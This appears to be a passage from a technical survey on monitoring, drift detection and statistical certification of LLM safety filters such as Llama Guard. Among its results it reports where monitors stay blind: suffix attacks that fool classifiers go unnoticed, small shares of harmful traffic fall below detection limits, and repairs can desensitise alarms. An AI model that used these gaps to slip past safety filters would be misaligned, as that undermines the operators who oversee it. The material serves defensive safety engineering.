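The monitor can also stay quiet when the filter fails. Leong collected 22 suffix attacks that had fooled one of the classifiers and streamed them through it. The monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because successful attacks receive scores much like those of harmless prompts. (Shortening the texts had removed the suffix from four of the 22, so the test was not entirely clean.)

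More varied harmless traffic can also raise false alarms. When Leong mixed ordinary instructions with code, creative writing and longer conversations, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. The reference data therefore have to resemble the product's real traffic, which may keep changing.

Small changes are harder to detect. In a simulation, the KS monitor detected shifted prompts 80% of the time only when they made up at least 20% of traffic. CUSUM, a method that accumulates small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4% of traffic after about 930 prompts. But on mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate was nearly 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results. If harmful prompts make up 0.1% of traffic, their number could triple and still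 be far below either detection limit.

### Reweighting the old data

After an alarm, an operator has old labelled data and new unlabelled traffic. Under covariate shift, the operator can in principle make the old data represent the new traffic by weighting each old example by its density ratio, which is how common such inputs are in the new traffic divided by how common they were in the old. This doesn't work for kinds of input that are missing from the old data.

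Leong used such weights to adjust conformal prediction, a method that gives each input a set of possible labels meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. To estimate the density ratios, Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated them perfectly and gave every old example almost no chance of being new. All the weights therefore hit the minimum Leong allowed, and because they were equal, the weighting had practically no effect.

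The main problem is that the embeddings have 768 to 4,096 dimensions and there were only a few hundred examples, so a regression can find differences that don't exist. When Leong randomly split one classifier's ordinary inputs into "old" and "new", the regression distinguished them with 94% accuracy on the examples it was fitted to, but did hardly better than chance on examples it wasn't fitted to.

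On the jailbreak prompts, compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets containing the true label from 55.5% to 88.5%. At 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again. The improvement also comes with no guarantee, because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, which is more than a covariate shift.

### Estimating errors without labels

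*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) monitors estimated errors instead of scores. The method, RCV, adds two small probes to an existing filter, one for inputs it passes and one for inputs it blocks. Each probe uses the filter's internal activations to estimate the probability that the verdict conflicts with the operator's policy. The probes' training labels come from a language model that applies the written policy.

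RCV reverses verdicts that are more likely wrong than right. This increased agreement with the labelling model in all six combinations of three filters and two datasets. RCV caught 29% to 81% of the harmful items the filters had passed.

If the probes are calibrated, their average estimate equals the filter's error rate, so the operator can calculate that rate without new labels. Suppose the filter passes 1,000 items, and a probe gives 900 of them a 1% chance of being harmful and the other 100 a 20% chance. The expected number of misses is 9 + 20 = 29.

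For monitoring, RCV counts how often the estimated probability of a correct verdict falls below 0.5 or 0.95, and raises an alarm if this happens unusually often. Sandoval and Topcu tested it on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm left out of the probes' training. In each run, they gradually raised one category's share of the traffic from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, after about 420 items from the new category had arrived.

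On traffic without new attacks, the RCV monitor gave false alarms in 14 of 90 runs, while a KS monitor on the filter's scores gave none in 90. The KS monitor also detected the new category in all 100 runs, though at a slightly higher median share of 13.4%. RCV's advantage as a detector is therefore doubtful.

RCV can also be used to repair probes. In a separate experiment, an alarm triggered the labelling of 300 new items to retrain the probes and another 300 to test them, with up to four attempts. By this test, retraining restored the required performance in 79 of 100 cases, and the median number of labels used across all 100 was 600. But the test allowed the share of harmful items caught to fall by five percentage points, and its standard error was three to seven points. In 35 of the 79 cases, the new probes caught no more harmful items in the test than the old ones. Some of the 79 may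 have passed only because the test was too small to detect a large loss.

Repairs can also make the monitor less sensitive. After each repair, Sandoval and Topcu added the new category to the reference traffic. In two of five longer sequences, a later campaign never set off an alarm because the reference traffic already contained so many attacks.

The error estimates are reliable only while the probes remain calibrated, and drift can destroy calibration. If a new kind of attack resembles the items with a 1% estimate, the estimated error rate stays low however many attacks get through. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover drift and that they haven't tested naturally occurring changes. Their data contain only single exchanges in English.

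RCV also needs access to the filter's activations. A version that used only the filter's score caught 3% to 70% of the missed harmful items, and did worse than the version with activations in every combination. For filters that expose even less, *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to predict which verdicts are wrong. On datasets left out of training, its most consistent methods predicted whether a verdict was correct with accuracy 10 to 26 percentage points higher than trusting every verdict. The benefit generally shrank as the filter's own accuracy rose.

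### When the definition of harm changes

No monitor that works without labels, including a test of the inputs, can detect a change in the labels alone. Activations, scores and RCV's estimates depend only on the text and on already trained models, so their distributions don't change if a company changes its policy while users keep sending the same kinds of prompt.

Suppose the company behind the coding assistant decides to permit most network scans, so η for these requests falls from 0.6 to 0.1. If the filter continues to block them, its error rate rises from 3.52% to 5.52% of traffic (1.80 + 3.60 + 0.12). Its scores don't change, and probes calibrated under the old policy still estimate an error rate of 3.52%.

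Sandoval and Topcu measured the effect of a similar change by adding a rule to their policy. Under this rule, a model's promise to help with a harmful request is a violation even if the reply contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two of the three filters, which had never learned this rule, caught about 12 percentage points fewer violations of it than of the rules they had learned. RCV reduced the gap to less than two points, but only after its probes had trained on examples labelled under the new policy.

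Changes in language can be partly visible to operators. If users adopt a new code word for a drug, a monitor may detect the unfamiliar word but not whether it is harmful. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines several monitors, including one that counts the toxic comments a filter has missed, which requires labels. For live use, the paper suggests delayed reviews or disagreement between models as substitutes, but disagreement reveals a new policy only if one of the models already applies it. When the paper's filter was moved to an unfamiliar hate-speech dataset, it caught 71% of the toxic comments. Retraining it on labelled examples, chosen largely because the filter was likely to get them wrong, raised this to 85%.

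With a few fresh labels, operators can detect a change that they could not detect from any amount of unlabelled traffic. If labellers review 11 random network scans, they have a 3% chance of marking at most three as harmful under the old policy and a 98% chance under the new one.

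## What can certify a deployed filter instead?

An operator can certify a finished filter by freezing it, drawing inputs at random from its traffic, labeling them and counting the filter's errors. Once the weights are fixed, the filter has a single unknown probability of error on a random input, which standard statistical methods can estimate from independent trials. This works whatever the margin exponent α, the smoothness β and the dimension d are, and whether or not gradient descent found a good minimum.

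### Counting misses

Suppose the filter's true miss rate is r. Each of m independent harmful inputs gets through with probability r, so the chance that none does is (1 − r)^m. If r is at least 0.1%, this chance is at most 0.999^m, which drops below 5% when m exceeds

log 0.05 / log 0.999 = 2,994.2.

A filter that catches all of 2,995 independent harmful examples therefore has a miss rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the filter misses some, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the largest miss rate r at which there is still a 5% chance of seeing so few misses. One miss in 2,995 gives a bound of 0.16%, and five give 0.35%.

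Simpler formulas can give a much looser bound from the same data. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(log 20 / (2m)) to the observed miss rate, however low that rate is. With no misses in 2,995 examples, the resulting bound is 2.2%, more than twenty times the exact bound.

The figure of 2,995 is a minimum, because a good filter can still fail the test. A filter that misses 0.05% of harmful inputs has only a 22% chance of catching all 2,995. To have an 80% chance of certifying that filter at 0.1%, the tester needs about 19,400 harmful examples and must allow up to 12 misses. If a developer tests twenty versions on the same examples and deploys one that caught them all, each version is allowed only a twentieth of the 5% failure probability, which raises the minimum to 5,989.

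The examples must also be drawn independently from the harmful inputs the filter will face, so a test on 2,995 prompts from a public collection of attacks certifies the filter only for that collection.

### Finding harmful examples when harm is rare

If one input in 1,000 is harmful, someone has to label about three million random inputs to collect 2,995 harmful examples. Certifying the false-alarm rate takes far fewer labels, since nearly every random input is harmless.

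Testers can need fewer labels if they sample suspicious inputs more often than ordinary ones. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) tests schemes that select inputs with probability proportional to a power of the classifier's score. Weighting each labelled input by the inverse of its selection probability keeps the estimate unbiased.

Suppose a filter receives a million inputs, 1,000 of them harmful, and passes 100 of the harmful ones. Of these misses, 90 are among the 10,000 passed inputs with the highest scores. Labelling 20,000 passed inputs at random would find about two misses, and the estimated total number of misses would have a standard error of about 70. If the tester labels all 10,000 high-scoring inputs and a random 10,000 of the rest, the standard error falls to about 31. Random sampling would need more than 90,000 labels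 to match that.

A better estimate may not give a better certificate. If an audit finds no harm in 10,000 of the low-scoring inputs, there could still be nearly 300 misses among the other 980,000. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that certifying that a pool of N excluded items contains fewer than m relevant ones requires about (N/m) × log(1/δ) labels, where δ is the permitted failure probability. This holds even if the pool contains no relevant items, and a plain random sample needs only a constant factor more labels than this minimum. Certifying fewer than 100 misses among a million passed inputs takes about 30,000 labels at 95% confidence.

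Scores reduce the number of labels needed for the certificate itself only if the tester assumes something about where harm lies. If a separate, more sensitive model picks out 1% of traffic and that 1% contains all the harm, then one selected input in ten is harmful, and finding 2,995 harmful examples takes about 30,000 labels instead of three million. The certificate then doesn't cover any harm outside the selected 1%. The filter's own score is a poor way to select inputs, because an attack that fools the filter completely gets a low score.

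### When the test labels are wrong

When harm is rare, even a small rate of labelling mistakes can badly distort a filter's measured miss rate. Suppose one in 1,000 inputs is harmful and labellers wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless inputs as harmful. About half of the inputs labelled harmful are then harmless, so a perfect filter would appear to miss half of all harm. Labelling harmful inputs as harmless is more dangerous because it can hide real misses. If the same model labelled both the training data and the test data, it may mislabel the same attacks that the filter misses, and the test would not count those misses.

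The true overall error is at most the measured error plus the label error rate, because a wrong verdict either differs from the label or matches a wrong label. The tester can estimate the label error rate by having experts recheck a random subset. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports such an audit of 30,908 image labels, 8.09% of which disagreed with corrected labels. Estimating that rate to within two percentage points typically took about 1,400 rechecked labels. Adding eight to ten points to an error bound would make it useless for most filters, so accurate test labels help more than additional ones.

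### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A developer can also use held-out data to choose a threshold, rather than to test one chosen in advance. If the cap on misses is 5%, it isn't enough to pick the threshold that lets through 5% of the held-out harmful examples, because that threshold is fitted to the sample and the true miss rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, and about half of the resulting classifiers exceeded the cap. Cross-validation did no better. Alfano and colleagues also chose their threshold by matching the held-out error rate to the cap, which may partly explain why their probe slightly exceeded its cap on false alarms in the test.

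Tong and colleagues give a rule that controls the error with stated confidence. For a cap on misses, the developer sorts the scores of n held-out harmful examples from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest, so that the filter blocks anything scoring at least that much. The true miss rate can exceed the cap r only if fewer than k of the n examples fall among the lowest-scoring fraction r of all harmful inputs. The probability of this is at most

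P(Bin(n, r) ≤ k − 1),

where Bin(n, r) is the number of successes in n independent trials with probability r. The developer picks the largest k for which this is at most 5%. With 1,000 harmful examples and a cap of 5%, k is 39, so the filter may let through 38 of the examples instead of 50. With fewer than 59 examples, no k works. For a cap of 0.1% the minimum is again 2,995, because setting the threshold at the lowest harmful score gives the same calculation as a test without misses.

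The rule works for any scoring network, as long as the held-out examples weren't used to train it. It doesn't limit false alarms, which may be common if the scores separate the classes poorly. Mislabelled examples can also make the filter block more than it needs to, because harmless examples labelled "harmful" tend to rank lowest, which reduces the threshold. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects this by choosing a different rank.

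*Conformal risk control* is a cheaper alternative with a weaker guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it to limit false alarms on whole conversations. If j of n harmless calibration conversations trigger an alarm at some threshold, the method accepts the threshold when

(j + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the cap. A new harmless conversation is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, so it has a chance of at most (j + 1)/(n + 1) of landing among those that trigger an alarm. With 1,000 conversations and a 5% cap, j can be as high as 49, compared with 38 under the high-confidence rule. Nineteen conversations are enough to use the method at all.

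The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but an operator has only one. At j = 49, the true false-alarm rate has about a 48% chance of exceeding 5%, though usually only slightly. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also test a high-confidence version, which they recommend when a single violation has serious consequences and there is enough calibration data.

In their experiments on red-teaming conversations, where people tried to provoke a language model into harmful replies, both versions kept false alarms within the cap. Calibration controls only false alarms, and the share of harmful conversations caught depends on the quality of the score. With scores from Llama Guard, the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations at every cap tested. On another dataset, with scores from a model trained to detect harm token by token, they caught nearly all.

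In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose language models to score emails for phishing and got only 10 or 11 distinct values, which leaves very few thresholds to choose from. For Claude Sonnet 4, conformal calibration reduced false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8% of legitimate emails, but the share of phishing emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%.

A classifier can also meet any guarantee on its overall error rate while making errors much more often on one group of inputs. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) studied a classifier that uses video of an operation to check whether surgeons have a safe view before they cut. Calibration held wrong confirmations at about 10% overall, but the rate was 17% to 21% on videos where experts disagreed. Switching to a high-confidence guarantee hardly helped, because it covered the same overall rate. Certifying the disputed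 videos separately helped, but for one scoring method it cut the share of safe views confirmed in time from 33% to 11%. The same could happen on a filter's borderline requests, where η is near 1/2.

### Certifying only the confident verdicts

A filter that can abstain, sending uncertain inputs to a person or a larger model, needs a certificate only for the inputs it decides itself. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study such certificates for systems that act only when a reliability score is high enough. They fix the score and the candidate thresholds, draw a fresh sample, and count the errors among the inputs on which the system acts. The exact binomial bound then certifies the precision, the share of those actions that are correct.

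With little data, the choice of bound can determine whether there is a certificate at all. In simulations with 200 calibration examples, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) found that an uncorrected threshold exceeded a 5% error budget in 49% to 73% of trials. Hoeffding's inequality was safe but certified nothing in eight of nine settings. In one of those eight, the exact binomial bound allowed the classifier to act on 54.5% of inputs.

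Priye and colleagues calculate in advance how likely a sample is to yield a certificate. If the target is 90% precision with 95% confidence and the system actually errs on 5% of its actions, an 80% chance of certification requires 179 examples on which the system acts. Certifying fifty categories at once, such as fifty separate policy rules, requires 450 examples per category. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, the number per category rises to 13,407, because 9% is so close to the permitted 10%.

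In one of their moderation tests, a simple classifier proposed comments to block from a pool in which 48.1% were toxic. At a target of 90% precision, the method certified 97% of the proposed blocks under a single guarantee and 85% when each of five kinds of toxicity needed its own guarantee. The certificate doesn't cover toxic comments that the classifier never proposed to block, so it doesn't limit the miss rate.

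Precision also depends heavily on prevalence. A filter that catches 90% of harmful inputs and flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 94.7% when half of all inputs are harmful, but 1.8% when one in 1,000 is.

Priye and colleagues measured how a change in prevalence affects a certified system, although they studied intent classification, not harm. The system sorts requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants, and some requests fit none of its categories. When they raised the share of such requests from about 6% in the original data to 30%, precision fell to 0.753, below the 0.90 target.

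| Response to the change | Precision | Share of requests acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the old data with the true proportions | 0.935 | 45.5% |
| Reweight with estimated proportions | 0.867 | 68.7% |

The system met the target again only with the true proportions, and it then had to abstain on more than half of all requests. An operator usually has to estimate these proportions, and estimated weights can collapse completely, as they did in Leong's tests on safety classifiers.

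Reweighting can't correct for changes to which answers are right. In an experiment that turned 5% of confident, correct outcomes into errors, recalibrating on fresh labels brought precision back to 0.913, with the system acting on 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no certificate was possible. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic reacted slowly and detected a 2.5% change in only 11.3% of cases.

### Bounds computed from the training data

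Holding out examples is hard when a developer has only a few hundred. *PAC-Bayes bounds* instead use the training examples and add a penalty for the filter's complexity. In the versions that currently work for large models, complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the trained filter.

Suppose every possible filter has a code of L bits, and no code is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the values of 2^(−L) then add up to at most 1. Before seeing any data, we can therefore allot each filter the share 2^(−L) of the 5% failure probability and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each. With 95% confidence, every filter satisfies

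error ≤ training error + √((L log 2 + log 20)/(2n)),

including the one that training happens to select. All the terms are known, and nothing depends on how the training worked.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies a tighter version to guard models. The method starts from a finished model, such as Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard, and counts only the bits needed to describe its further training. For one model, training with LoRA, a standard method that trains small additional matrices, took about two million bits to describe. Even with 300,567 examples, this makes the second term of the formula 1.5, so the bound is useless. The paper's most compact method, LoRA-GT, trains between one and four numbers per layer and rounds them coarsely. In one case, the numbers and their scale take 80 bits, which makes the second term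 0.01.

The next table gives the range over five guard models, at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Training examples | Bound on error, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, standard LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

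These are real certificates for neural safety filters, and on BeaverTails they are within about two percentage points of the measured error. But to get them, the developer has to accept a less accurate filter. If a standard LoRA filter erred on 14.1% of 3,000 held-out BeaverTails examples, the exact binomial bound would be about 15.2%, which is lower than the best figure in the table. Holding out those examples would take only 1% of the data.

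Lamb and colleagues compared held-out bounds with training-data bounds for LoRA-GT. The held-out bounds became tighter once the developer reserved about 10% of the data on the two smallest datasets, or about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two differed by at most three points. The training-data bound is most clearly advantageous when the developer cannot spare even 80 examples for a held-out set.

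It also requires that nobody used the certification examples to build the original guard model, which may be hard to verify for public datasets. It bounds only overall error, so it doesn't limit the miss rate when harm is rare.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best compression for whole language models. A "student" model generates candidate training texts, a "teacher" selects among them, and the code records only the selections. Models trained with the usual ratio of data to parameters need about one bit per parameter, and the resulting bounds are the tightest so far for models with billions of parameters. However, the bounds limit next-token prediction error rather than a harm classifier's error, and they apply to the student, not the teacher. Even at one bit per parameter, the bound for a filter with 0.6 billion parameters would have a second term of about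 13 with the Qwen Team's 1.19 million samples. That is why Lamb and colleagues take the original guard model as given.

### Verifying regions of the representation

Even extensive testing covers only a sample of possible inputs. *Formal verification* aims to prove that a filter is right on every input in some region. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* for three toxic-text classifiers they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

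Proving anything about a whole transformer is currently too difficult, so they examine only its last step. The network turns a text into a vector x, and the final layer computes the score σ(w·x + b), where σ is an increasing function. The researchers computed x for 10,000 toxic statements and drew a box around the resulting points. Inside the box, each coordinate xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ, so the lowest possible value of w·x + b is

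Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If the score is above the threshold at this one corner, the classifier flags every point in the box. The check is exact and takes almost no time.

Every box failed for all three classifiers, including smaller boxes drawn around clusters of similar statements. Kezins and colleagues interpret the failures as proof of safety holes. The evidence for holes is sound, but it comes mainly from ordinary testing. Some of the toxic statements used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below the thresholds, and a box that contains a misclassified statement can't pass. A failing corner, by contrast, may be a vector that no text produces, and there is no known way to turn it back into text.

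If a box passed, the classifier would be certain to flag any text whose vector falls inside it, but new harmful texts could still fall outside. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic statements set aside to check it, and the clusters contained at most 28%. Neither method covers kinds of harm absent from the original 10,000 statements.

The researchers also fitted Gaussian distributions to the vectors and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures describe the fitted distributions, which may not resemble the distribution of real texts. GPT-2 has a higher figure than Llama, even though its classifier caught only 85 of 100 toxic statements in a separate test and Llama's caught all of them.

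That small test supports a more useful guarantee. For each classifier, the researchers also considered a cautious threshold, set at the lowest score among the 100 toxic test statements. By Tong and colleagues' rule, the miss rate at this threshold is at most 3.0% with 95% confidence, if the 100 were a random sample of the toxic statements the classifier will receive.

### Renewing a certificate

All the statistical certificates assume that future inputs resemble the sample, but different changes invalidate them. A bound on the miss rate still holds when the share of harmful inputs changes, as long as the mix of harmful inputs stays the same, whereas a bound on precision or overall error does not. Lamb and colleagues' certificates require the distributions of both the prompts and the filtered model's replies to stay the same, so the guarantee no longer holds after a change to a new version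 of that model, or even to a new system prompt.

Operators can renew a certificate by auditing the filter repeatedly with fresh labels. If they sample at random from a log of past traffic, they don't have to assume anything about how users behave. All the randomness comes from the auditor's draw, so the bound holds even if attackers wrote half the log. Suppose a filter passed ten million messages last month. If the auditor labels a random 30,000 of them under the current policy and finds none harmful, then fewer than 1,000 harmful messages got through, with 95% confidence. Unlike a drift alarm, this audit also detects changes in policy.

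However, the audit result applies only to last month. An attack discovered the day after an audit can succeed until the next audit, so the operator has to decide how long a gap between audits is tolerable. A drift alarm is a good reason to run the next audit early.

If an operator issues twelve monthly certificates at 95% confidence from independent audits, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 46%. To be 95% confident in all twelve, the operator must divide the 5% error allowance among them, which raises the minimum for a 0.1% miss rate from 2,995 harmful examples per audit to 5,478. An auditor who checks the bound after every label and stops once it is low enough also needs a different method, because the binomial bound requires a sample size fixed in advance. Confidence sequences, which *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* uses for its label audits, remain valid whenever the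 auditor stops.

The table compares the routes by the three requirements for a certificate.

| Route | Does it concern the filter in use? | Are all constants known? | Does it hold on deployment traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Yes | Yes | If traffic matches the test sample |
| Threshold from ranked scores | Yes | Yes | If scores in the capped class keep their distribution |
| Conformal risk control | Only on average over calibration sets | Yes | If traffic is exchangeable with the calibration data |
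| Selective certificate | Yes, where the filter doesn't abstain | Yes | If traffic matches, including its prevalence of harm |
| PAC-Bayes bound | Yes, if the developer deploys the compressed version | Yes | If prompts and the monitored model stay the same |
| Verified region | Its final layer only | Yes | For any text that lands in the region, but harmful texts may not |
| Audit of logged traffic | Yes | Yes | For the logged period only |
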